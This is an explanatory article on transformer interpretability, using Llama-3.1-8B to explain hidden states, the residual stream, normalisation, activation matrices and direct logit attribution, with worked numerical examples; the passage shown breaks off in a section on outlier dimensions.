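# Layer-by-layer activations in transformers: what they contain, how many dimensions they use, and how they are read

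## What is a hidden state, and what does a layer's activation matrix contain?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It splits text into tokens (words, parts of words, and punctuation marks), holds a vector of numbers for each token, and revises these vectors in a series of layers to predict the next token. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after a given layer. Interpretability, which tries to explain how trained networks arrive at their outputs, depends heavily on hidden states because they record what the network computed for a particular text, whereas the model's weights are the same for every text.

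Llama-3.1-8B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because anyone can download its weights and record its activations, and researchers still do. It has 32 layers, hidden states of 4,096 numbers (the model's width, written d) and a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens (Meta, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, 2024). It is a decoder-only model, meaning that it predicts each token from the ones before it.

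### One forward pass

A forward pass is a single run of the network from text to prediction. A tokenizer cuts the text into T tokens and replaces each one with its number in the vocabulary. Each token then gets a starting vector from the embedding, a table with one row of 4,096 learned numbers per vocabulary entry. In Llama, this vector depends only on the token, so every occurrence of "the" starts with the same vector. Word order enters later, inside attention, where the model rotates the vectors it compares by an angle that depends on their position. Older models such as GPT-2 instead add a learned position vector to each starting vector.

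The vectors then pass through 32 layers, also called blocks. A block contains two sub-layers, attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), and changes a hidden state h in two steps:

m = h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))

h′ = m + MLP(RMSNorm(m))

Each sub-layer adds its output to the vector already there. Researchers call this running sum, which passes through the whole network, the residual stream.

RMSNorm, short for root mean square normalisation, rescales a vector before a sub-layer uses it. In the form that *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) writes out, a vector x with d entries becomes a vector y with entries

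yᵢ = γᵢ · xᵢ / √( (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d²) / d + ε )

where the γᵢ are learned scale factors, one per coordinate, and ε is a small constant for numerical stability. Take d = 2, set both scale factors to 1 and ignore ε. The vector (3, 4) has a mean square of 12.5, whose root is 3.54, so it becomes (0.85, 1.13). The vector (30, 40) becomes exactly the same thing. Normalisation thus discards a vector's length and, apart from the effect of the γᵢ, keeps its direction. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed the operation as a cheaper replacement for layer normalisation, which also subtracts the mean of the entries. They found comparable performance and running times 7 to 64% lower, depending on the model. In Llama only the copy that enters a sub-layer goes through this rescaling. The hidden state itself continues at its original length.

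Attention is the only step where the vector at one position can affect the vector at another. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 attention heads per layer. From the normalised vectors, each head computes a query, a key and a value for every position, each a vector of 128 numbers (groups of four heads share their keys and values to save memory). For position t, the head takes the dot product of t's query with the keys of positions 1 to t and divides the resulting scores by √128. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. The head uses these weights to average the values, and an output matrix maps the average back to 4,096 numbers. The layer's attention output is the sum of these results over all heads. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability, gives this sum in its equations for the standard design. In a text of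 two tokens, the first token can only attend to itself, with weight 1. The second might give weight 0.7 to the first token and 0.3 to itself, so its average would be 0.7 times the first token's value plus 0.3 times its own.

The MLP works on each position separately. It expands the normalised vector to 14,336 numbers, applies a nonlinear function, and maps the result back to 4,096. These 14,336 hidden units are the layer's neurons. Llama uses a gated variant called SwiGLU, which expands the vector twice, passes one expansion through a smooth threshold function, and multiplies the two entry by entry before mapping back.

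The last block's output goes through one more RMSNorm and then the unembedding, a matrix that turns each hidden state into 128,000 scores called logits, one per vocabulary token. A softmax over the logits gives the probabilities for the next token. The model does this at all positions at once, and the logits at position t predict token t + 1.

### The activation matrix

The activation matrix X for layer l stacks the T hidden states after that layer, one per row, so its size is T by d. Layer 0 is the embeddings. *Formulation* (Loftus, Ripa and Troitskii, 2024), a set of course notes on transformer notation, uses the same layout. Barez and colleagues use the transpose, with one column per token, so readers often need to transpose formulas before comparing them across papers.

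For a text of 1,000 tokens, each activation matrix in Llama-3.1-8B has 1,000 × 4,096 entries, or about 4.1 million. Counting the embedding, there are 33 such matrices, which hold about 135 million numbers and take up 270 MB at two bytes each. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) records 32 layers and 96 generated tokens per answer, also at width 4,096. Each answer takes up about 25 MB, so ten thousand would need about 250 GB. Many studies therefore keep only a few layers or a few positions.

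A row of X belongs to one position, but it can hold information about earlier tokens as well as the one there. In the formal description given in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), attention at position t uses the states at t and all preceding positions, while the MLP treats each position independently. Row t therefore depends only on tokens 1 to t. In "the bank by the river", the row for "bank" does not depend on "river" at any layer. Adding a paragraph at the end of a text adds rows to X and leaves the existing ones unchanged, apart from rounding. The first row depends only on the first token, which is usually the same special marker in Llama texts, so that row is usually the same for every text.

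A column of X holds the values of one coordinate at all T positions. The architecture gives little reason to expect each column to have its own meaning. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that rotating all the hidden states, and rotating the weight matrices to match, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, call a coordinate a "unit" rather than a "neuron" because no discrete computing element corresponds to it.

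Elhage and colleagues write an attention head's output as a product in which the T-by-T table of attention weights acts across positions, while the value and output matrices act on the vector at each position. In the T-by-d layout, the attention weights therefore mix rows, and the fixed value and output matrices mix columns in the same way for every row.

The rank of X is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a weighted sum of the others. Counting independent columns gives the same number, so the rank cannot exceed the smaller of T and d. For the 1,000-token text, it is at most 1,000, even though each row has 4,096 entries. At layer 0 in Llama, repeated tokens have identical embeddings, so a text with 400 distinct tokens has a rank of at most 400 there, however long it is.

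### Singular values and the Gram matrix

Rank counts a direction the same whether the rows use it heavily or barely. Singular values measure how heavily the rows use each direction. Suppose a text has two tokens, the model has width 2, and the activation matrix has rows (3, 1) and (3, −1). Neither row is a multiple of the other, so the rank is 2, but the rows lie mostly along the first coordinate.

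The largest singular value is the square root of the rows' total squared projection onto the direction that makes this total largest. Here that direction is (1, 0). Both rows project onto it with value 3, so the largest singular value is √(9 + 9) = √18, about 4.24. The next singular value is calculated the same way, using only directions perpendicular to the first. Along (0, 1) the projections are 1 and −1, which gives √2, about 1.41. The squared singular values, 18 and 2, add up to 20, the sum of the squares of all four entries, so the first direction accounts for 90% of the total. The rank is the number of nonzero singular values.

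The singular values of X can also be found from the Gram matrix, XXᵀ, which is a T-by-T table of the dot products between rows. In the example, each row has a dot product of 10 with itself and 8 with the other, so the table has rows (10, 8) and (8, 10). Multiplying this table by (1, 1) gives (18, 18), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, −2). It stretches these two directions by factors of 18 and 2, which are its eigenvalues and the squares of the singular values of X. The same relation holds for any matrix. For the 1,000-token text, the Gram matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, which makes it more practical than the 4,096-by-4,096 matrix XᵀX, which has the same nonzero eigenvalues. Rotating the coordinates does not change the Gram matrix, because it depends only on the lengths of the rows and the angles between them.

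Many analyses first centre the matrix by subtracting the average row from every row, which can greatly change the singular values. In the example, the average row is (3, 0), and subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), with singular values √2 and 0. The direction that carried 90% of the total has disappeared because both tokens had the same value along it. A statement about how many dimensions a layer uses is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the researchers centred the data.

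### Where to record, and what can go wrong

The hidden state has three natural recording points in each block: before attention (h), between attention and the MLP (m), and after the block (h′). The state after one block is the state before attention in the next, so a 32-layer model has 65 distinct states, including the embedding. Fernando and Guitchounts record the states before attention and before the MLP, which gives 64 recordings. GPT-J, an older open model that *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) uses alongside Llama, has no state between attention and the MLP because it runs them in parallel and sums the results.

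Two widely used libraries give access to these points. Hugging Face's Transformers returns a list of states called `hidden_states`, and TransformerLens, an interpretability library, labels each recording point by name. For a Llama model with blocks numbered from 1 to 32 (TransformerLens itself numbers blocks from 0), the correspondence is as follows.

| Recording point | TransformerLens name | Entry in Hugging Face's list |
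|---|---|---|
| Before attention in block l | `hook_resid_pre` | l − 1 |
| Before the MLP in block l | `hook_resid_mid` | none |
| After block l, for l below 32 | `hook_resid_post` | l |
| After block 32 | `hook_resid_post` | none |
| After the final normalisation | `ln_final.hook_normalized` | 32 |

The best-known mistake is to confuse the states in the last two rows. Hugging Face's *Model outputs* describes the list as one entry for the embeddings plus one for each layer, and warns that some models process the last hidden state further before returning it. The appendix of *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports, from a check of the library's source code (version 5.19.0), that in Llama and the similar Qwen2 models every entry before the last is a raw state, while the last is taken after the final RMSNorm. The raw output of block 32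 is therefore missing from the list, and a researcher who wants it has to capture it separately. A plot of the length of the hidden states in this list will show a change at the last layer that comes from the RMSNorm and not from a block. TransformerLens avoids the ambiguity by giving the two states separate names (*The Hook System*).

How much it matters whether the final state is raw or normalised depends on the measurement. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) compared the two in diffusion language models, which fill in masked tokens over several passes instead of writing from left to right. It used small classifiers trained on hidden states to predict whether the model's answer was correct. Each classifier was scored by AUC, the probability that it ranks a correct answer above an incorrect one (0.5 is guessing). Normalising the final state lowered the AUC from 0.838 to 0.816 for DiffuCoder-7B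 and raised it from 0.684 to 0.698 for LLaDA-flash. LLaDA-flash's AUC peaked at 0.800 at another layer, so it was lower at the final layer with or without normalisation.

Layer numbering is a second source of error. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists Llama-3.1-8B with 33 layers of 4,096 "neurons" each. It apparently counts the embedding as a layer, and its neurons are coordinates of the hidden state, not the 14,336 units of the MLP. *Linear Probes Transfer* numbers layers from 0 without the embedding, so its layer 16 is the state after the 17th block. In *Curved Knowledge in Flat Models* (2026), layer 0 is the embedding and layer 16 is the state after the 16th block. That study records layer 32 before the final normalisation, so its vector differs from entry 32 in Hugging Face's list.

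Researchers also need to check software names. The same component is at `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, and library updates can break code that relies on such paths. *nnterp* (2025), which presents a tool for standardising the names, cites a change in version 4.54 of Transformers that affected Qwen and Llama. Documentation can also be ambiguous. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes the attention module's output as the residual stream after attention, although that output is normally only what attention adds to the stream. A researcher can check the recorded state by comparing it with the block's output minus the MLP's output, which is the true state between attention and the MLP.

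### What the matrices leave out

A forward pass computes more than hidden states. Each attention head also produces a T-by-T table of attention weights, called its attention pattern. For 1,000 tokens and 32 heads in each of 32 layers, these tables have about 1.02 billion entries, nearly eight times as many as the 33 activation matrices. Almost half of the entries are zero because no position attends to later ones. The neurons produce another 459 million values. None of these counts includes the model's 8 billion weights.

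With the model's weights, one can recompute all of this from the tokens, or everything downstream of a layer from its activation matrix. The matrices alone are not enough, because the difference between the states before and after a block is the sum of the attention and MLP outputs, and many pairs of outputs have the same sum. Recording the state between the two separates them, but one still can't tell which of the 32 heads contributed what, or which earlier positions the information came from. Neuron values are just as hard to recover, since 14,336 of them feed an output of only 4,096 numbers and many combinations give the same result.

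### One text or many

Researchers use similar names for a second kind of matrix, the dataset matrix, which stacks one vector from each of N texts, all taken at a single layer, into an N-by-d matrix. For example, Fernando and Guitchounts take the last token's activations from 1,000 samples of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. At each recording point in Llama-3.1-8B, this gives a 1,000-by-4,096 matrix, the same shape as the activation matrix of one 1,000-token text. But the rows of the dataset matrix vary because they come from separate texts, whereas an activation matrix's rows come from successive positions in one text and share most of their context.

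The two-token example shows how much the results can differ. The first text has rows (3, 1) and (3, −1), as before, and a second text has rows (−3, 1) and (−3, −1). The first coordinate now tracks the text's topic and the second tracks position. All the variation within the first text lies along the second coordinate after centring. The dataset matrix of last tokens has rows (3, −1) and (−3, −1), and all its variation lies along the first coordinate after centring. Both matrices have the same singular values before centring, 4.24 and 1.41. A direction that accounts for most of the variation in one kind of matrix can account for none in the other, and a dimension count from one does not apply to the other.

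Building a dataset matrix also requires choosing how to reduce each text to one vector, a step called pooling. Decoder-only models are commonly pooled by taking the last token's row, because only that row can depend on the whole text. *Weakly Supervised Distillation* gives another reason for using the last token, which is that signs of hallucination should be most concentrated in the state just before the next prediction. This is an expectation, not a result of testing the alternatives. A drawback is that the last token is often a full stop or a formatting marker, and its state is used to predict whatever comes next.

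Mean pooling averages all the rows. This makes the result less dependent on any one token, but it gives equal weight to early rows, which the model computed from only the start of the text. The average can also depend on the text's length. If all texts open with the same marker, that marker adds the same vector to every sum, but its weight in the average is 1/T, so it contributes more in short texts. In the toy example, the means are (3, 0) and (−3, 0). The positional coordinate averages to zero in both, so the pooled matrix has rank 1, while the last-token matrix has rank 2. Some studies average only some of the rows. *Linear Probes Transfer*, for example, averages those for the last eight tokens of the prompt.

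The order of pooling and normalisation also matters, as *A Heckler in the Hidden State* notes. Take two hidden states, (30, 40) and (3, −4). Normalising each and then averaging gives (0.85, 0), because both count equally and their second coordinates cancel. Averaging first gives (16.5, 18), which normalises to (0.96, 1.04), because the longer vector dominates the average. Padding can cause errors in both average and last-token pooling. When researchers process texts of different lengths together, they fill the shorter ones with dummy tokens, and careless code may include these in the average or use one as the last token. To avoid this, *Curved Knowledge* specifies the last non-padding token, and *Linear Probes Transfer* puts the padding on the left so that the final positions always hold real text.

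## Why can an activation be read as a sum of what earlier layers wrote?

Because sub-layers change the hidden state only by adding to it, the state after any block equals the embedding plus everything they have added so far. For one token position, let h₀ be the embedding, aₗ the attention output in block l, and pₗ the MLP output in block l. Then

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + pₗ

Replacing hₗ₋₁ by its own formula, and repeating this down to the embedding, gives

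hₗ = h₀ + (a₁ + p₁) + (a₂ + p₂) + … + (aₗ + pₗ)

The final hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B is therefore a sum of 65 vectors, one from the embedding and 64 from the sub-layers. This holds exactly for every text and doesn't require the sub-layers to be linear. The model computes p₂₀ from the earlier terms nonlinearly, but then adds it to the total.

Elhage and colleagues based a method for reverse-engineering transformers on this sum. In their terms, a sub-layer "reads" from the residual stream by multiplying it by a weight matrix, and "writes" to it by adding the result of another matrix multiplication. They describe the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and all layers interact through it.

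### Where the sum comes from

The design predates transformers, and its purpose was to make deep networks trainable. Srivastava, Greff and Schmidhuber (2015), in *Highway Networks*, gave each layer a learned gate T, with values between 0 and 1, that mixes the layer's result H(x) with its input x:

y = H(x) · T(x) + x · (1 − T(x))

Highway networks started training with their gates nearly closed, so that layers mostly copied their input. They could then be trained with 100 layers, a depth at which ordinary networks did badly. But the gate also multiplies the copied input, so each layer rescales what earlier layers contributed.

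*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced residual networks (ResNets), dropped the gate and used y = F(x) + x. After the addition, the network still applied a nonlinear function that sets negative entries to zero, so the output was not quite a sum either. In *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2016) moved that function onto the branch that computes F. This left only addition on the main path, so they could write the state at any depth as the input plus the outputs of all earlier layers, which is the formula above.

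In a test on a 110-layer image classifier with 54 residual units, multiplying the main path by 0.5 at every unit shrank the input's share by a factor of 2⁵⁴, and the network failed to train properly. Halving the layer outputs as well allowed it to train, but its error was 12.35%, compared with 6.61% for the unmodified network.

Llama keeps the sum intact by normalising only the copy of the activation that enters each sub-layer, a design called pre-norm. The original transformer normalised the total after each addition, which rescaled all the earlier terms, so the activation was not a simple sum of what earlier layers wrote.

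### Attention heads add separately

The attention output can be split further, into a sum of one vector per head. Code for attention usually joins the heads' results into one long vector and multiplies it by an output matrix. In Llama, 32 results of 128 numbers each make a vector of 4,096. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is the same as cutting the output matrix into one block of columns per head, multiplying each head's result by its own block, and adding the products.

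Suppose two heads each produce one number, 2 and 3, and the output matrix has columns (1, 0) and (1, 1). Multiplying the matrix by the joined vector (2, 3) gives 2 · (1, 0) + 3 · (1, 1) = (5, 3). The first head adds (2, 0) and the second adds (3, 3), and neither addition depends on the other head's result.

If each attention head is counted separately, the final state in Llama-3.1-8B is a sum of 1,057 terms: the embedding, the outputs of 1,024 heads and the outputs of 32 MLPs. Each MLP output is also a sum of fixed vectors, one per neuron, each scaled by that neuron's activation. Splitting the MLPs this way replaces their 32 terms with 458,752.

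Elhage and colleagues write the action of one head as A ⊗ W_O W_V. Here A is the T-by-T attention pattern, W_V is the matrix that produces values, and W_O is the head's block of the output matrix. The symbol ⊗ (a tensor product) means that the two parts act on different sides of the activation matrix. With one token per row, and X standing for the normalised activation matrix, the head's output is

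A X (W_O W_V)ᵀ

A mixes rows and W_O W_V mixes columns, so the two steps can be done in either order. For example, suppose two tokens have rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The first token gives all its weight to itself, the second gives 0.7 to the first and 0.3 to itself, and W_O W_V turns any vector (a, b) into (0, 2a). Mixing the rows first gives (1, 0) and (0.7, 0.3), which W_O W_V turns into (0, 2) and (0, 1.4). Applying W_O W_V first gives (0, 2) and (0, 0), and mixing these rows also gives (0, 2) and (0, 1.4). Where information is taken from is therefore set separately from what is taken and how it is written.

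In Llama, W_O W_V is a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, but its rank is at most 128 because a head's value vector has only 128 numbers. A head can therefore write only to a subspace of at most 128 dimensions. W_O and W_V are the same for every text, but the attention pattern A depends on the text through a softmax, which is not linear. If a researcher records A in one run and holds it fixed in another, the head's output becomes a linear function of X.

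### Virtual weights and paths

A matrix multiplied by a sum equals the sum of the separate products, so each earlier term makes a separate contribution when a later layer reads the stream. Suppose a neuron in block 3 writes (0, 2) for each unit of activation, and a neuron in block 20 reads the stream with weights (1, 3). Ignoring normalisation, each unit of activation in the early neuron adds 1 · 0 + 3 · 2 = 6 to the later neuron's input. If the later neuron's weights were (1, 0), this contribution would be zero, and the early neuron would have no direct influence on the later one.

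Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights because they connect two layers directly, even if many others lie between them. They measured how strongly two attention heads interact by dividing the size of the product of the heads' matrices by the sizes of the individual matrices. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they reported that only one first-layer head, which attends mainly to the previous token, interacted substantially with the second layer. The second-layer heads it feeds are induction heads, which look for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. A later correction reported that a software bug had made some interactions between heads look weaker than they were. The corrected figure kept the main connection but showed more interaction, including two induction heads that also rely on a head attending to the last several tokens.

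The same multiplication can extend from the input tokens to the logits. In a model with one attention layer and no MLP, and leaving out normalisation, the logits are the product of an unembedding W_U, the attention layer and an embedding W_E. Because the attention layer passes on its input and adds the heads' outputs, the product expands into

Id ⊗ W_U W_E + Σ Aₕ ⊗ (W_U W_Oʰ W_Vʰ W_E)

where the sum runs over the heads h, and Id means that no information moves between positions. Elhage and colleagues call this a path expansion, since each term follows one route from token to logits.

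The term W_U W_E is the direct path, which uses only the current token, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which, as "Obama" follows "Barack". Each of the other terms also involves an earlier token that a head attends to, so these terms can learn patterns such as "keep … in mind", where "keep" is the earlier token, "in" is the current one and "mind" is the prediction. In these models, 10 of the 12 heads mainly raised the scores of the tokens they attended to, judging by the eigenvalues of their matrices.

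The expansion also explains some of the model's mistakes. The current token affects how much a head attends to "keep", but what the head then writes depends only on "keep". A head that raises the logit of "mind" after "keep … in" and the logit of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the logit of "bay" after "keep … in".

The method becomes unwieldy as models grow. Even for one head, the table linking 50,000 source tokens to 50,000 possible outputs has 2.5 billion entries. With two layers of 12 heads there are 169 paths: one direct, 24 through a single head, and 144 through a head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues found that removing the 144 two-head paths made little difference in their small model, but they expected such paths to matter more in larger ones. MLPs are a more basic obstacle because their nonlinear function prevents the matrices on either side from being multiplied together,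 so the expansion can describe what reaches a neuron or what happens to its output, but it can't trace a path through the neuron.

### The stream as shared memory

What a layer writes stays in the sum unless another layer cancels it. Layers can write to different subspaces (sets of directions, which need not line up with coordinates) without interfering with each other. Elhage and colleagues therefore compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory. In the large models they checked, the embedding and unembedding matrices mostly use a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves the rest free for passing information between layers.

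A layer can delete something from the sum only by adding its negative. If the stream holds (3, 1), a layer can clear the first coordinate by reading the 3 and writing (−3, 0). Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in the weights. Some MLP neurons write in nearly the opposite direction to the one they read from, and some heads attend mainly to the current token and write the negative of part of what they read. As they note, these components might delete information only in certain contexts, so we can't tell from the weights alone how often they do it.

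Space in the residual stream is probably scarce. An MLP typically has four neurons for every dimension of the stream. By the midpoint of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers have contained 25 × 4 = 100 neurons per dimension, and the later layers contain about as many. All communication between the two groups at a given position goes through the stream. Llama-3.1-8B has 3.5 neurons per dimension in each layer, which gives 56 on either side of its midpoint. Elhage and colleagues infer that the stream must carry many signals in superposition, using directions that overlap. The count shows that neurons can't all have their own dimension, but it doesn't measure how much information passes through the stream, since many neurons may be inactive on a given token or write similar things.

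### Splitting a prediction among components

Apart from the final normalisation, a transformer computes its logits by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so each logit can be split into contributions from the components that wrote to the stream. This method is called direct logit attribution.

Suppose a small model has width 2 and, for now, no normalisation. The embedding is (1, 0), a head writes (0, 2), and an MLP writes (2, −1), so the final state is their sum, (3, 1). The unembedding has the vector (1, 1) for token A and (0, 1) for token B. The final state's dot products with these vectors are the logits, 4 for A and 1 for B. Taking the dot products separately shows that the embedding, head and MLP contribute 1, 2 and 1 to A's logit, and 0, 2 and −1 to B's.

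| Component | Vector written | Token A | Token B | A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Head | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| MLP | (2, −1) | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Total | (3, 1) | 4 | 1 | 3 |

The head contributes the most to A's logit, but it raises B's logit by the same amount. Because the softmax depends only on differences between logits, the head's direct contribution doesn't favour A over B. The MLP supplies two thirds of A's lead. Researchers therefore often attribute the difference between two logits, or first subtract the average logit, as Rushing and Nanda (2024) do in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*.

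### How normalisation breaks the sum

If an RMSNorm with its learned scale factors set to 1 comes before the unembedding, it divides the final state (3, 1) by √((9 + 1) / 2), about 2.24, and the logits become 1.79 and 0.45. The attribution still adds up exactly if every entry in the table is divided by this same recorded scale. Barez and colleagues describe this as the usual approximation in interpretability, in which researchers fold the fixed parts of normalisation into neighbouring weights and treat the remaining division as a reweighting of the components.

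The attribution can be wrong about what would happen without a component, because removing the component can change the scale. Removing the MLP's output leaves (1, 2), and the scale falls to √((1 + 4) / 2), about 1.58.

| | Scale | Embedding's part of A | Head's part of A | MLP's part of A | Logit A | Logit B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All components | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 1.79 | 0.45 |
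| Without the MLP | 1.58 | 0.63 | 1.26 | none | 1.90 | 1.26 |

The other components write the same vectors as before, but their contributions grow by 41% because the model divides them by a smaller number. Removing the MLP raises A's logit to 1.90, although the attribution implies a drop to 1.34 because it puts the MLP's contribution at 0.45. A's lead over B falls from 1.34 to 0.63, a smaller drop than the attribution implies.

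Rushing and Nanda give a formula for this. If S is the original scale, S′ the scale after the change, and D the change in the component's direct contribution at the original scale, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × D

In the example, S/S′ is 1.41 and D is −0.45, which gives 0.74 − 0.63 = 0.11, the same rise as in the table. They argue that components often write in similar directions, so removing one usually shortens the total and shrinks the scale.

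They checked this on a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, an open model. That layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation can respond to a change in the head's output. On the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer, replacing its output with that from an unrelated text lowered the normalisation scale in 91% of cases, and replacing it with zeros lowered the scale in all of them.

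*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) measured the resulting error in GPT-2 Small. The paper compared each attention head's direct logit attribution with its true direct effect, found by subtracting the head's output from the final state and recomputing the normalisation. Over 1,000 texts, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, which is large enough to make small differences between heads hard to trust.

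### Direct contributions and total effects

Even a perfect account of the last step would leave out a component's effects through later layers. In the example without normalisation, suppose the MLP has a single neuron. Its activation is the second coordinate of its input minus 1, or zero if that result is negative, and the MLP writes (2, −1) times the activation. After the head has written (0, 2), the state is (1, 2), so the activation is 1 and the MLP writes (2, −1) as before.

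Without the head, the state is (1, 0) and the neuron stays at zero. The logits are then 1 and 0, so A's lead falls from 3 to 1, even though the head's direct contribution to that lead was zero. Halving the head's output to (0, 1) also leaves the neuron at zero and A's lead at 1, so the effect is not proportional to what the head writes.

Later layers can also make up for a missing component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled one attention layer in a language model, another compensated. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly disables parts of a network during training and might have taught the models to cope with the loss.

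Rushing and Nanda found similar compensation, which they call self-repair, for individual heads across ordinary text. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the correct token's logit but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. They attribute perhaps 30% of it to the normalisation scale. Part of the rest came from small sets of MLP neurons that normally cancel some of a head's output and do so less when that output is missing.

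A component's direct contribution to a logit can therefore be much smaller or much larger than its total effect. The direct contribution is the amount the component itself added to the logit in one forward pass. Finding out what the model would have done without the component requires changing the component and rerunning the rest of the model.

### Models without normalisation

One way to avoid the difficulties normalisation causes is to remove it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) showed that this was possible for GPT-2 Small, and Baroni and colleagues extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-2's layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of a vector's entries. The method replaces that standard deviation with a fixed number, its average over many tokens, in one normalisation step at a time. After each replacement,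 the model is trained briefly so that it can adapt.

The resulting models predict text almost as well. On a filtered collection of texts, their loss (average prediction error, measured in log probability) was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best comparison model's, and longer training did not close the gap. The largest model also failed badly on a few unusual texts, which raised its average loss on the unfiltered collection from 2.4 to 130, although its median loss barely changed.

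Direct logit attribution is exact in these models, whereas it had an error of 49% in the original GPT-2 Small. But attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the total effect of changing an activation, did not become more accurate. Baroni and colleagues conclude that its errors probably come from the other nonlinear parts of the model.

The new models were also overconfident. GPT-2 normally has a few "confidence neurons" in its last MLP, which have large output weights but change all logits by nearly the same amount, so their direct contributions hardly affect which token gets the highest logit. In the original model, these neurons work through the normalisation scale, which is also what makes attribution inexact. Disabling them no longer had any effect once the scale was fixed.

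In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) gradually replaced normalisation with a fixed scaling during initial training. In models of 1 to 30 million parameters trained on simple stories, doing this inside the blocks raised the loss by 0.7 to 1.5%. The final normalisation was harder to remove because it keeps the length of the last hidden state from affecting the logits. Without it, the logits grow in proportion to that length, so once the correct token has the highest logit, training can reduce the loss just by making the vector longer. The logits grew rapidly until the researchers added a penalty that held the vector near a fixed length.

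Their most stable version keeps the final normalisation, the one that makes direct logit attribution inexact. So far, the clearest evidence that large language models can work without any normalisation comes from GPT-2, and it is weak evidence about whether attributions in an unmodified Llama are accurate.

### How linear are the layers?

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and finds a linear map that gives the same output. Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, did this for several model families, including Llama 3, by recording the normalisation scales, attention patterns and nonlinear parts of the MLPs for one text and treating them as constants. The rest of the computation is linear, so the final state is the sum of each input token's embedding multiplied by a matrix for that token. At standard numerical precision, this sum matched the model's final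 state with a relative error of about one in a million.

Golden's matrices are exact only for the text that produced them, and not even for small changes to its embeddings, so their accuracy does not mean that the model is nearly linear. A function that many MLPs use, x · s(x), where s(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ), shows the difference. At x = 2, s is 0.88 and the function equals 1.76. Holding s at 0.88 gives a linear function that is exactly right at 2, but at 3 it gives 2.64 instead of 2.86. Similarly, the matrices can show how one output was put together, but not how the model would respond to a different input. Averaging a model's ordinary derivatives over many texts gives an approximate map that can be reused.

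A stricter test is to fit one linear map to a layer and try it on new text. Whipp (2026), in *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?*, fitted the best linear map from each MLP's input to its output in three small models. In GPT-2 Small, the map accounted for 99.6% of the variance in the third block's MLP output but only 22% in the ninth. Pythia-160M has the same width, depth and activation function but showed a quite different pattern across layers. In the second block, the map accounted for 95% of the variance in GPT-2 and 45% in Pythia, so the architecture alone does not determine how linear an MLP is. Adding a few products of input features to the fit usually explained less than one more percentage point of the variance.

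How linear a block appears also depends on how the map is fitted. For GPT-2's second block, Whipp first trained a linear map by gradient descent for 3,000 steps, and it explained only about 25% of the variance. Solving for the best map directly gave the 95%. Anyone relying on the trained map would have mistaken slow training for nonlinearity.

How much variance a linear map explains is also different from how well it preserves the model's predictions. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (Balogh, 2026) replaced single MLPs with linear maps in six models and measured the change in perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse. In GPT-2 Large, perplexity rose by 0.4 to 3.7%, depending on the layer. In Pythia-2.8B, it rose by 1.9% for the least affected layer and 513% for the first. How much a token needed the nonlinear MLP was almost uncorrelated between two sets of Wikipedia articles (0.04),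 which suggests that context matters more than the token itself. A small rise in perplexity does not show that an MLP is close to linear, because the rest of the residual stream bypasses the MLP unchanged and later layers can compensate.

Replacing several blocks with linear maps is much harder than replacing one. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) fitted linear maps to whole blocks of Mistral 7B, a model similar in size to Llama-3.1-8B. The share of variance they explained rose from 17% in the first block to 93% in the last, and replacing only the last block increased perplexity by 1.71. After five replacements in sequence, perplexity had risen by 151, and the share explained had dropped from 94% to 60%. Each replacement added an error to the residual stream and changed the inputs to later blocks, so maps fitted to the original activations fitted the new ones less well.

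## Why do a few tokens and coordinates dominate the matrix?

In a trained language model's activation matrix, a few columns hold much larger values than the others, and one row, usually the first, can have hundreds of times the norm of the other rows. They largely determine the matrix's singular values, and so affect most of the statistics researchers use to compare layers.

### Outlier dimensions

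Large columns are surprising because rotating the hidden states and weights together leaves a transformer's output unchanged, so training should not favor any single coordinate. A vector of length 64 that points in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has entries of typical size 1, and even its largest entry is usually only about 4.

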